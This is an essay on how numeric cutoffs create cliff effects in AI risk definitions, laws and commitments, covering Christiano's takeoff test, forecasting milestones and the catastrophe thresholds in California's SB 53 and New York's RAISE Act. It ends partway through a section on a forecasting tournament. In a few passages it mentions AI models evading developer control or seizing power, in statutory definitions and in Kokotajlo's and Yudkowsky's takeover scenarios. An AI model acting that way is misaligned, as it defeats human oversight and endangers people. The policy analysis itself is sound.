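# Cliff Effects from Numeric Cutoffs in AI Risk Definitions, Laws and Commitments

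## What is a cliff effect, and what makes a cutoff arbitrary?

A cliff effect is a large change in label or consequence caused by a very small change in a measured quantity. It occurs at a cutoff, a number that triggers a label, a duty or an action. Scholars of tax and welfare use the term mostly for cases where a household loses a benefit all at once because its income passes a limit, but cliff effects can also occur at an exam's pass mark or a legal age.

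Many statements about AI risk depend on numeric cutoffs. An AI takeoff is the period in which AI's effects on the world go from modest to very large. Under one well-known definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties, once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic). The AI developer Anthropic has tied a safety commitment to the point at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress. Critics often call such numbers arbitrary, but the word covers several different complaints, and one of them can be right about a given cutoff while the others are wrong.

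### Smooth and bumpy laws

A number such as 10^25 creates a cliff only when somebody ties a consequence to it, and whether there is a cliff depends on how that consequence changes with the measured quantity. In *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (2016), the law professor Adam Kolber calls such a relation smooth when a gradual change in the input causes a gradual change in the output, as with a dimmer switch, and bumpy when a gradual change in the input sometimes has no effect and sometimes a dramatic one, as with an ordinary light switch.

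Some US jurisdictions, for instance, punish drug dealing more heavily within 1,000 feet of a school, and Arkansas can add ten years to the sentence. Dealers at 100 feet and 900 feet face the same increase, while a dealer at 1,001 feet faces none, although culpability hardly changes between 1,000 and 1,001 feet. Kolber calls this "rounding error" because courts have to round a finely graded degree of blame to the nearest available sentence. As a result, some people spend far more or far less time in prison than they deserve.

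Lawyers have long distinguished between rules and standards. "No driving above sixty miles per hour" is a rule, while "no driving at an unsafe speed" is a standard, which fits the law's purpose better but leaves more to the judgement of police and courts. Kolber argues that this distinction is separate from the one between smooth and bumpy laws, because rules and standards are two ways of saying where the line lies, and neither determines what happens to someone who crosses it. A flat $100 fine for speeding is very bumpy, and a fine of $10 for each mile per hour over the limit is much smoother, even though both use a numeric limit. A legislature therefore cannot get rid of a cliff by replacing a number with words. A law that put heavy duties on "highly dangerous models" would be as bumpy as one that put them on models above 10^25 FLOP, and developers would find it harder to tell which models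 it covered.

Whether a relation looks bumpy also depends on which input one plots. Kolber gives the example of two drunk drivers who swerve home along the same route with the same recklessness, one of whom kills a skateboarder. If blame is plotted against recklessness alone, any extra blame for the driver who killed someone looks like a sudden jump. People who think he deserves it are counting harm as a second input, and blame rises gradually with harm too, since he would deserve less for hitting a dog. A cliff effect is therefore a defect only to the extent that the consequence jumps without a matching jump in what people care about. If risk did climb steeply at some level of training compute, a duty that jumped at that level would be a fair response.

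### Notches and kinks

Economists distinguish between a notch, where the total burden jumps at a cutoff, and a kink, where the rate of further burden changes without a jump in the total. The tax scholar Daniel Shaviro (2010) gives a simple example of a notch: a 10% income tax that falls only on people earning $100,000 or more, and applies to all of their income. Someone earning $99,999.99 owes nothing, but one more cent of income costs her $10,000 in tax. She would then need to earn about $111,111 to have as much left as before, and anyone earning between $100,000 and that amount would have more left if they earned just under $100,000. If the 10% applied only to income above $100,000, the cutoff would be just as sharp but would create a kink, because reaching $100,000 would add no tax and each dollar above it would add 10 cents.

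The US tax code has numeric cutoffs both with and without cliffs. Viswanathan's *The Hidden Costs of Cliff Effects in the Internal Revenue Code* gives the example of the credit towards insurance premiums under the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010. In his figures, a single person with a $7,000 premium and an income of $45,960, exactly four times the federal poverty level, received a credit of $2,634, the part of the premium above 9.5% of income. At an income of $45,961 the credit was zero, so the last dollar carried a marginal tax rate of 263,400%. Ordinary income tax brackets also have numeric cutoffs, but they don't create cliffs. In 2015, a single filer whose income passed $37,450 moved from a rate of 15% to one of 25%, but only on the income above that figure.

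Congress suspended the health credit's cliff in 2021 and let it return at the end of 2025. KFF's *A Steep Subsidy Cliff Looms for Older Middle-Income Enrollees* (2025) estimated that a 60-year-old with an income of $62,000 would then pay $6,175 a year in premiums, while one with $2,000 more income would pay $14,931, a difference of $8,756. According to KFF's *What We Know So Far About 2026 ACA Marketplace Enrollment* (2026), people with incomes between four and five times the poverty level made up 3% of sign-ups in 2025 but accounted for 27% of the fall in sign-ups in 2026. Sign-ups fell by 44% in this group and by 4% among the poorest enrollees, who also paid more but kept some help.

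Income and tax are both measured in dollars, so Viswanathan can say exactly when an income-based jump becomes a cliff. It does so when an extra dollar of income costs the taxpayer more than a dollar. Below that rate, he calls it a phaseout. In AI policy, training compute, paperwork and the chance of a disaster have no common unit, so what counts as "a large change" in the definition of a cliff effect is a matter of judgement.

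### Three meanings of "arbitrary"

In *Arbitrariness*, the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott (2014) writes, "Arbitrariness is a lack of reason." He reserves "arbitrary government" for rule by the mere will of the rulers, which is narrower than government that errs. His definition is useful here because it raises the question of what the reason must be for.

Critics who call a cutoff arbitrary sometimes mean that nobody can give a reason for choosing that number over nearby ones. For example, a regulator may have good reasons to set a cutoff near 10^25 FLOP but no reason to choose 1.0 × 10^25 over 1.1 × 10^25.

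A cutoff can also be called arbitrary because the measured quantity is a poor proxy for what matters. In 2016, people with more than $3,400 in investment income could not get the US Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low earners. Viswanathan says the cap was meant to exclude people with substantial assets, which the tax authority does not record. As a result, a parent with $19,000 in wages and $5,000 from investments got nothing, while a better-off parent with $25,000 in wages qualified. He also imagines a $100 tax credit for everyone under six feet tall. That cutoff would be clear, but changing the height would not make it sensible.

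Another complaint may be that nothing in the world changes at the cutoff. The US Gas Guzzler Tax rises in steps as a car's fuel economy falls, by about $800 on average between a rating that ends in .5 and one that ends in .4. Fuel economy is a good proxy here, since the tax exists to improve it. But the social benefit of a more efficient car does not change in steps, as the economist Joel Slemrod points out in *Buenas notches* (2013). Water, by contrast, does change at its freezing point.

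These complaints call for different fixes. If the proxy is poor, policymakers need to measure something else, because moving the number will not help. If nothing in the world changes abruptly at the cutoff, the measured quantity may be fine, but policymakers need to justify the size of the jump in consequences. If another number would have worked equally well, usually nothing needs fixing. Once people have planned around one number, switching can even make things worse, as with changing a speed limit to 66 when every sign on the road is marked 65.

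### The heap and the speed limit

The sorites paradox shows why a numeric cutoff can be worth having even when other numbers would do equally well. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and if some number of grains does not make a heap, adding one more will not make it one. By repeating this step, we can conclude that a million grains do not make a heap either. We can also start from the premise that a million grains do make a heap, remove one grain at a time, and conclude that a single grain is a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces the puzzle to Eubulides in the fourth century BC and attributes it to the "tolerance" of vague words: if such a word applies to one case, it seems to apply to any case only slightly different.

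Most philosophers who work on vagueness think the sorites argument contains a mistake, though they disagree about where. Some hold that "heap" has a sharp boundary that nobody can know. Others hold that the word leaves a middle range undecided, and that a sentence is true when it is true on every admissible way of making the word precise. On both accounts, a million grains are plainly a heap and one grain is not. A lawmaker who picks a number in the middle range is choosing one admissible way of making a vague word precise, and the fact that she could have chosen another does not count against her choice.

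One more operation never turns a safe model into a dangerous one, but a regulator who rejected every proposed compute cutoff for that reason would end up with no cutoff at all. The encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Dorothy Edgington on a dieter who reasons the same way, not caring about the difference any one chocolate will make.

Lawyers usually illustrate this reply with a speed limit. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a set of comments on California's plans for advanced AI, concede that there is something inherently arbitrary about setting a limit at 65 miles per hour rather than 66. They answer that every field of regulation has this problem and that governments regulate anyway.

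The speed-limit comparison seems to answer the complaint about neighbouring numbers, but it doesn't show that speed is a good proxy for danger or that compute is a good proxy for risk. Arnold and Bernardo argue for compute separately. They write that it currently correlates strongly with advanced capabilities and is hard to circumvent, but that it tracks risk less closely than direct tests of capability do and may go out of date as developers find cheaper ways to build strong models. The comparison doesn't justify a cliff either. Viswanathan observes that regulation requires lines but does not require stark differences between people just on either side of them. A driver going 66 in a 65 zone typically risks a modest fine, but if she risked her licence, she would have a much stronger reason to ask why the limit is 65.

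There are arguments for cliffs. Kolber grants that bumpy laws can save on court costs, limit officials' discretion and give fair notice, though he thinks criminal law is bumpier than those aims require. Slemrod finds notches worse than smoother tax schedules unless one counts administrative costs or the possibility that people notice a notch more readily, and he reports little evidence about that possibility. Scholars also disagree about whether a gradual scale is practical in a given case. Fox and Goldin (2020), in *Sharp Lines and Sliding Scales in Tax Law*, think it often is, while Eisenberg, in *Discontinuities in Criminal Law*, replies for criminal law that people disagree about what the inputs and outputs are.

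### What people use cutoffs for

How much a cliff matters depends on what the cutoff is for. Cutoffs in AI risk have four purposes: defining a word, filtering cases for scrutiny, triggering a duty and forbidding an act.

When a cutoff only defines a word, such as "slow takeoff" or "catastrophe", nobody directly gains or loses anything when the label changes, but it is hard to know where to put the number. In *Line Drawing in the Dark*, Kolber (2021) imagines a hundred women lined up by height and a person who must mark the point at which they become "tall". Without a purpose, such as reaching a particular shelf or playing professional basketball, no place for the mark is better than any other. Definitions also tend to acquire consequences later, when a statute or contract borrows the word. For one kind of tax-free takeover, US tax law defines "control" of a company as at least 80% of the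 votes and 80% of all other stock, so a buyer who ends up with 79% of the votes has made a taxable purchase.

A filter selects cases for a closer look. Arnold and Bernardo recommend using training compute as an initial filter, with capability tests to make up for its limitations. A poor proxy does less damage in this role, provided the closer look takes little effort and models found harmless face no further requirements. The more serious error is missing a dangerous model just below the cutoff, because it is never tested.

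The concepts of notches and kinks apply to cutoffs that trigger duties. The notch is trivial if passing the cutoff means filing a one-page form. But if it means outside audits and a new security programme, a developer just above the cutoff bears a burden that a nearly identical rival just below it avoids.

Some cutoffs forbid an act outright, such as training or releasing a model. Such a ban is hard to apply by degrees, because a company either releases a model or doesn't. Some people argue that any yes-or-no decision needs a cutoff somewhere.

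One number can serve several of these purposes. The EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold helps to define a legal category, identifies models for the regulator's attention and triggers duties. People who defend it as a filter may not disagree with people who attack it as a judgment of which models are dangerous.

### What would count as evidence

Critics say that sharp cutoffs invite gaming, are too sensitive to noise and mislead debate. Each criticism should be judged against the alternatives to a sharp cutoff. Slemrod argues that the cost of a tax notch depends on which other policies are available, and the same reasoning applies equally to a compute threshold or a company's promise to stop.

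Gaming means changing the measured quantity without changing what matters, so a developer that stays under a cutoff by building a model with less potential for harm is not gaming it. Slemrod recounts that when Indonesia taxed motorcycles more lightly than cars, manufacturers brought out a three-wheeled motorcycle with benches for up to eight passengers. The usual statistical sign of gaming is bunching, an excess of cases just on the favourable side of the line, though company records of a redesign would be stronger evidence. Detecting bunching requires fine-grained data. KFF found more sign-ups in 2026 among people with incomes between three and four times the poverty level, just below the cliff. Some of them may have lowered their reported income to get there, but the band is too wide to tell. An even spread of cases across a cutoff that imposes a heavy burden and is easy to avoid would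 be evidence against gaming, but it should be read with some caution. Slemrod cites research on Pakistani wage earners, many of whom had incomes in ranges where earning slightly less would have left them better off, apparently because they could not easily adjust.

The charge about noise is that small errors near a cutoff can have large effects. Kolber notes that putting a line slightly out of place changes the outcome a little in a smooth system but can distort it massively in a bumpy one. Measurement errors have the same effect. Suppose the pass mark on a test is 50 and the test has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points. A model whose true score is 51 will land on the wrong side about 31% of the time, and one whose true score is 55 less than 1% of the time. The charge is therefore stronger if repeated tests of one model fall on both sides of a cutoff, or if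 equally defensible methods disagree about which side it is on. It is weaker if most cases lie far from the cutoff compared with the error. Arnold and Bernardo make this point about training compute, which they say varies so widely between models that developers will typically know whether a law covers them.

Misleading debate is the hardest of the three to test. Kolber complains that legal scholars argue about how to classify conduct without saying what should follow from the classification, so readers cannot tell a real disagreement from a verbal one. One check is to restate the dispute without the label. Suppose two forecasters disagree about whether an AI takeoff will be slow, and each draws a curve of world output for the next twenty years. If the curves are nearly the same but fall on either side of the definition's cutoff, the disagreement was about the cutoff. If the curves are far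 apart, the label fairly summarized a real dispute, and because the cutoff is a fixed number, people can eventually use it to check whether one of the forecasters was wrong.

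## When does an AI takeoff count as slow?

In 2018 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a numeric test for takeoff speed that many people in the debate adopted. Under his test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling starts. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year and doubling in one takes 100%, while the world economy now grows by roughly 3% a year. Christiano added that other pairs should follow the same pattern, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

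The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier defined takeoff speeds by duration in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. By that standard, many takeoffs that Christiano would call slow are moderate.

Christiano wanted to express a disagreement about the years before very powerful AI exists. He expected that, years before anyone built AI capable of doubling the economy in a year, weaker AI would raise growth to something like 50%. Governments and companies would then make their most important decisions about AI in a world that was already changing very fast. He thought believers in a fast takeoff pictured a world much like that of 2018, except that somebody was about to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

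In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), the research group AI Impacts checked whether anything faster than a slow takeoff would be unprecedented. It searched estimates of past world output from Wikipedia for times when output doubled in n years without having already doubled in 4n years or less, and found two. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming, with no record of an earlier doubling in 24,000 years or less. The evidence for the older case is thin because estimates for that period are sparse.

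In another case, output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before 1300. AI Impacts did not count this near miss because output had doubled within the 1,200 years ending a century earlier, in 1200.

Christiano once said he had set his cutoff roughly to break any plausible historical precedent. He withdrew that description when somebody pointed him to these results, though he suspected that better data would make the ancient accelerations look less sharp. He no longer remembered exactly how he had chosen the number. He had a reason to pick a ratio that would be unusual in history, but apparently none to pick four over three or five.

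### Two similar curves with opposite labels

The following example is the author's own calculation. Suppose world output grows in proportion to (T − t)^(−k), where t is the current date, T is the date at which the curve would become infinite, and k is a positive constant. No real economy reaches infinity, so the curve can only describe the period before T. Each doubling takes a fixed fraction, r = 2^(−1/k), of the time the previous one took. This fraction is one half when k = 1 and one quarter when k = 0.5.

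A doubling that begins u years before T ends ru years before T, so it lasts (1 − r)u years. The one-year doubling therefore begins 1/(1 − r) years before T, and the four-year doubling ends 4r/(1 − r) years before T. The four-year doubling ends by the time the one-year doubling begins if 4r is at least 1, which is true exactly when k is at least 0.5.

| k | Four-year doubling ends | One-year doubling begins | Order | Label |
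|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 1.383 years before T | 1.346 years before T | four-year doubling ends about two weeks earlier | slow |
| 0.49 | 1.284 years before T | 1.321 years before T | four-year doubling ends about two weeks later | fast |

The two economies are nearly the same. If they have equal output 20 years before T, when both are growing at about 2.5% a year, then by 16 months before T one has grown 4.0-fold and the other 3.8-fold. Statisticians who measure world output year by year could not tell which doubling came first. Yet the definition labels only one of these economies "fast", and it gives the same label to a very different curve with k = 0.2, on which each doubling takes only 1/32 as long as the last.

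A different ratio would only move the cliff. The label would flip at k = 0.63 if the definition required a three-year doubling before the one-year doubling, and at k = 0.43 if it required a five-year doubling. Adding the eight-before-two test would not move the flip on this curve, because the ratio is still four.

Christiano later produced a similar cliff with a more realistic model. He was answering the objection that AI could improve gradually for years yet barely affect total output until near the end, because it starts as such a small share of the economy. Suppose AI can fully replace human workers, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling begins when AI and humans each produce one unit, because a year later AI produces three units and the total has risen from two to four. Four years before that doubling begins,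 AI produces almost nothing and the total is about one unit. With a little ordinary growth in human output, total output just doubles over those four years. The takeoff is therefore slow if AI output grows threefold a year or less, and fast if it grows by more than that.

He guessed at the time that AI output was growing faster than threefold a year, though he expected other forces to slow the takeoff, such as people and AI producing more together than separately. He raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%, but said that almost all of it now lay in worlds quite close to the boundary. He also thought it fairly likely that takeoff would be fast on some measures of output and slow on others, depending largely on how one valued AI research against other mental work. He therefore thought the world might well end up near the cutoff in his own definition, where the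 label would depend on how output was valued.

### Is output the right thing to measure?

Other critics object to measuring output at all. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues that economic growth is overrated as a measure of when advanced AI will arrive and how fast it will take off. He argues that the date that matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. World output rises only after companies have deployed a technology widely, which may take years, and an AI system trying to seize power would not have to wait that long.

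Kokotajlo's historical comparison is European conquest. European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but he reads the data as showing that growth in world output only really picked up around 1850. He admits that the analogy is loose and that the point of no return could also come years after growth speeds up. He reported that Christiano remained unconvinced when they discussed it. Christiano expected companies to develop AI products much faster than earlier technologies, so that each generation could speed up the economy before a substantially better one arrived.

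Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, made a related complaint in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He rejected Christiano's picture of a fast takeoff, in which growth leaps from 3% to 3,000% a year, and mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% until everybody suddenly died. He was willing to argue that no four-year doubling would come before a one-year doubling, provided that an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counted as a one-year doubling. That puts him on the "fast" side, along with anyone who expects the curve with k = 0.49. But on that curve growth passes 10% a year about five years before T, giving people years of obvious warning, whereas Yudkowsky expected no warning from the growth figures.

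Output may also lag behind AI for ordinary economic reasons. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) say that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline, which would double output in about 14 to 18 years. In the "extreme" scenario modeled by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Growth reaches 15% a year, but output still takes about five years to double at that rate, so Christiano's test could not yet classify the takeoff as slow or fast.

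### What "slow" suggests

The word "slow" has also caused confusion. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raemon (2024), a writer on the forum LessWrong, says he long took it to mean a takeoff that lasts longer in calendar time. Christiano's definition is about whether growth builds up smoothly, and a smooth takeoff may well reach very powerful AI sooner. If people use each generation of AI to help build the next, progress compounds early. In a sharp takeoff, AI contributes little to AI development until near the end. Raemon weakly expects the smooth path to be quicker on average.

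He thinks the wording has wasted a lot of time on LessWrong and will mislead policymakers, who will hear "slow" and assume they have longer to prepare. He prefers "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard". One reader suggested a name that describes the prediction, such as "slow doubling before faster doubling".

Adopting Raemon's terms would still leave open the empirical question of whether smooth takeoffs arrive sooner. Christiano had written that slow takeoff seems to mean AI has a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky called this disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect the large impacts to come later, counting from today.

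The cliff is a separate problem from the choice of metric or the name. Changing the ratio would not satisfy Kokotajlo, who doubts that output measures what we need to know. Renaming slow takeoff would satisfy Raemon, but the label would still flip at k = 0.5. Even with a much better measure than output, a single cutoff could give two nearly identical histories opposite labels.

### Why keep a crisp test?

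Kokotajlo proposed a definition without numbers, in which a takeoff is slower the more that certain conditions hold in the period leading up to the point of no return. These conditions include early accidents that serve as warnings, wide awareness of the risk, and several competing powers. He acknowledged that nobody could apply this definition precisely, but he thought it was more important for a definition to capture what mattered than to be easy to apply.

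A precise definition makes forecasts easier to compare, as it did with Kokotajlo's own. He once put the chance of a fast takeoff at 70% in the intuitive sense, and said it would be more like 85% on the output definition. Christiano's figure on the output definition was then 30%. Because both men gave figures for the same fixed definition, a reader can tell that they disagreed about more than wording, and that 15 points of Kokotajlo's estimate depended on what "fast" meant.

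A crisp test can also provide evidence against a prediction before the final result is in. Suppose world output grows by about 3% in both 2025 and 2026. To complete a four-year doubling by the end of 2028, it would have to grow by about 37% a year in 2027 and 2028. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano himself now thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. If very powerful AI arrived that soon and output doubled within a year shortly afterwards, the takeoff would almost certainly count as fast. If Moll and Imas are right about growth, neither the four-year nor the one-year doubling will happen for a long time, however capable AI becomes.

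Nobody can confirm a one-year doubling until it has happened, and on Kokotajlo's view it may then be too late to act. Christiano's family of ratios helps a little. On the curve with k = 0.5, the first two-year doubling ends about four months before the first one-year doubling does, so the eight-before-two test can be applied that much sooner. In a real economy with booms and recessions, the tests might also disagree, which would suggest that the case was close.

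### Curves and distributions

Forecasters can avoid having to call a takeoff slow or fast by drawing the curve of progress they expect. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, does this for physical technology such as batteries, robots and spacecraft. She supposes that AI automates all the intellectual work of scientists in these fields in 2028, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, the fields would then make in each calendar year.

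On Cotra's fast view, AI first improves itself for some months while physical technology hardly changes. It then produces inventions in months, weeks or even days that would have taken people centuries. On her slow view, AI also has to automate the physical side of its own production, including making chips and machines. The acceleration is more gradual and starts to show earlier, but the world still becomes unrecognizable within years. She suspects many sceptics would draw a nearly flat line. Cotra still calls her curves "fast" and "slow", but readers can see how far apart they are, and a forecaster who expects something in between can draw a different curve.

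Another approach is to name two milestones and give probabilities for the time between them. The researcher Tom Davidson did this in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson gave roughly a 25% chance that takeoff would take less than a year, 50% less than three years and 80% less than ten. These figures assume that AI capable of all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100.

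The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, uses more milestones. An Automated Coder can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. A Superhuman AI Researcher can also replace its human researchers. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence is far better than the best humans at them. When the group published its *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecaster Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance of going from Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 60% chance of doing so in under three years. If new evidence made him expect a slightly slower takeoff, those percentages would fall slightly, so the relation between his evidence and his forecast is smooth in Kolber's terms.

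The group's forecasts moved sharply in November 2026, after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated how fast AI was progressing at Anthropic, a company that had set itself a cutoff at doubled progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7. They now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down, and they give a 35% to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. Their estimates for the Superhuman AI Researcher varied widely by method. The group's main model, restricted to runs that matched the 1.7 figure, gave a median of February 2027. Extending the trend in AI's skill at choosing research directions gave July or September 2027, and extending the productivity gains that staff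 reported gave mid-2028.

### Do the milestones have cliffs too?

Each of these milestones has numeric cutoffs in its definition. In the AI Futures Project's model, an Automated Coder may use up to 5% of a company's computing power. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. Nobody has a strong reason to prefer 95% to 94%. A superintelligence must be twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional, which is hard to measure.

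These cutoffs usually do little harm, because they yield dates and durations rather than labels. If AI ability is rising steadily, lowering the cutoff from 95% of jobs to 94% makes the forecast date only slightly earlier. The model also uses the same formulas before and after each milestone.

Large changes to a milestone do matter. Davidson also measured takeoff from when AI could automate 20% of AI research and development, rather than 20% of tasks in the whole economy, to when it could automate all of that research. This lowered his probability of a takeoff shorter than three years from about 50% to about 30%. He expects AI to automate AI research earlier than the rest of the economy, so the new starting point comes when progress is slower. Comparing two takeoff forecasts therefore requires checking which milestones they use. Cotra adds that people who expect artificial general intelligence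 (AGI) soonest often use the term for a weaker kind of AI, which makes the time from AGI to superintelligence look longer.

A milestone can also be hard to connect to anything measurable now. The AI Futures Project at first used time horizon to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. Time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. In the spring, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut the horizon he thought necessary, at 80% success, from three years to one because a new model had impressed him. He estimated at the time that horizons were doubling every four months. On a simple exponential trend at that rate, the change alone would bring the milestone forward by about six months.

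By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead doubted whether any finite horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, and had added methods based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The shape of the trend matters even more than the required horizon. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the AI Futures Project's model because one parameter, which determines whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. This swing is far larger than any from adjusting the 5% limit on computing power, but it comes from uncertainty about the trend and would remain if the milestone had no numeric cutoffs.

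Cliff effects return when people reduce a probability distribution to a headline. A forecast of December 2027 and one of January 2028 are a month apart, but only the first supports the claim that something will happen "in 2027". The word "likely" also has a cutoff, usually at 50%. Mowshowitz disagrees with the AI Futures Project's view that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. He puts the chance below 50%, "but not so far under". He and the AI Futures Project may be only a few percentage points apart, and both want AI companies to slow down.

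## How many deaths or dollars make an AI catastrophe?

Laws and forecasts about AI set very different thresholds for a "catastrophe". Lawmakers in California and New York chose more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and surveys, chose more than 10% of humanity dead. That is about 800 million people today, or sixteen million times the states' number. The states attach legal duties to their cutoff, while the institute's affects the probabilities people quote in arguments about how dangerous AI is, without creating duties.

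### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evades the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

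New York's RAISE Act has the same definition, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes. The wording comes from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which replaced the act's original text. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul has signed the final version, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

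Both laws apply only to developers of very large models. The largest of these developers must publish a plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. No covered developer may make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. California also protects employees who report a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, and it bars cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

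These duties apply whether or not anyone has died, so the developer has to compare the figure of 50 with a forecast. Forecasts of events such as biological attacks are very uncertain. A developer who thinks a model could help somebody kill 40 people with a pathogen can hardly rule out 60 deaths, so a cutoff of 60 would work much like a cutoff of 50 at the planning stage. The meaning of "foreseeable and material" matters more, and neither legislature attached a probability to those words.

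The cliff is sharper after an incident. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. A single death or injury is enough if the developer has lost control of a model or somebody has gained unauthorized access to its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. But if an ordinary user follows a model's instructions and releases a poison gas, the death toll matters. If 51 people die, the developer must report harm from a catastrophic risk, but if 40 die and nobody else is seriously injured, it arguably need not report anything. Even so, the cliff is small, because the extra burden is a report and neither law sets a penalty for the catastrophe itself. The maximum fine for failing to report is $1 million in California, and in New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

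### Twenty incidents of forty deaths

The "single incident" condition can matter more than the number of deaths required. Suppose a group uses a model's expert help to carry out twenty chemical attacks in a year, and each kills 40 people. The attacks kill 800 people in total, but none exceeds the 50-death cutoff, while a single attack that killed 51 people would.

Neither law defines "a single incident," so lawyers could argue about whether the attacks were separate. They could have the same argument about a malicious program that disrupts forty hospitals overnight and causes two deaths at each.

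An earlier draft of SB 53 treated such cases differently. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes a version with a cutoff of more than 100 people, but the harm could arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Under that wording, the twenty attacks could have counted as one scheme with 800 victims. A committee analysis for the California Assembly also gave 100, while a later one, from September 2025, gave 50 and mentioned only a single incident. Lawmakers had broadened the definition by halving the number, but they had also stopped linked attacks from being added together.

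There is a good reason for some condition of this kind. In 2025, the FBI received reports of nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). If AI models contributed to a twentieth of those losses, thousands of ordinary frauds would together pass $1 billion. The draft's wording would have excluded unrelated frauds but still let a court count attacks by the same group together.

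The condition also limits the planning duties less than the example suggests. After several attacks that killed 40 people each, a developer could hardly claim that an attack killing 51 was unforeseeable.

### "Mass casualties" without a number

California's previous attempt, SB 1047, had a vaguer cutoff and much heavier consequences. The bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), defined "critical harm" to include mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It set no number for "mass" casualties. It allowed damage from a "series of cyberattacks" to be added together, and it also covered other grave harms of "comparable severity".

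A developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm. It also had to pay for an outside audit every year and be able to shut its models down. The vaguer "unreasonable risk" wording did not remove the cliff, as Kolber's account of bumpy laws would predict, because a release was still either lawful or unlawful.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. He objected that it would hold large AI systems to "stringent standards" even when they were doing very simple things, according to Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025). Raising the threshold for deaths or damage would not have addressed this objection, which was about how many uses of AI the bill would burden.

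SB 1047 handled inflation better because it would have adjusted its dollar amounts every year, while SB 53 leaves the $1 billion fixed. SB 53 requires an annual review of several of its definitions, but "catastrophic risk" is not among them. If prices rise by 3% a year, $1 billion will buy in ten years what about $740 million buys now, so the cutoff will gradually fall in real terms.

### A tenth of humanity

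In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters" (people with strong records on earlier questions) estimated the chance of various disasters. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people being left. It used these definitions only to specify what the forecasters were predicting.

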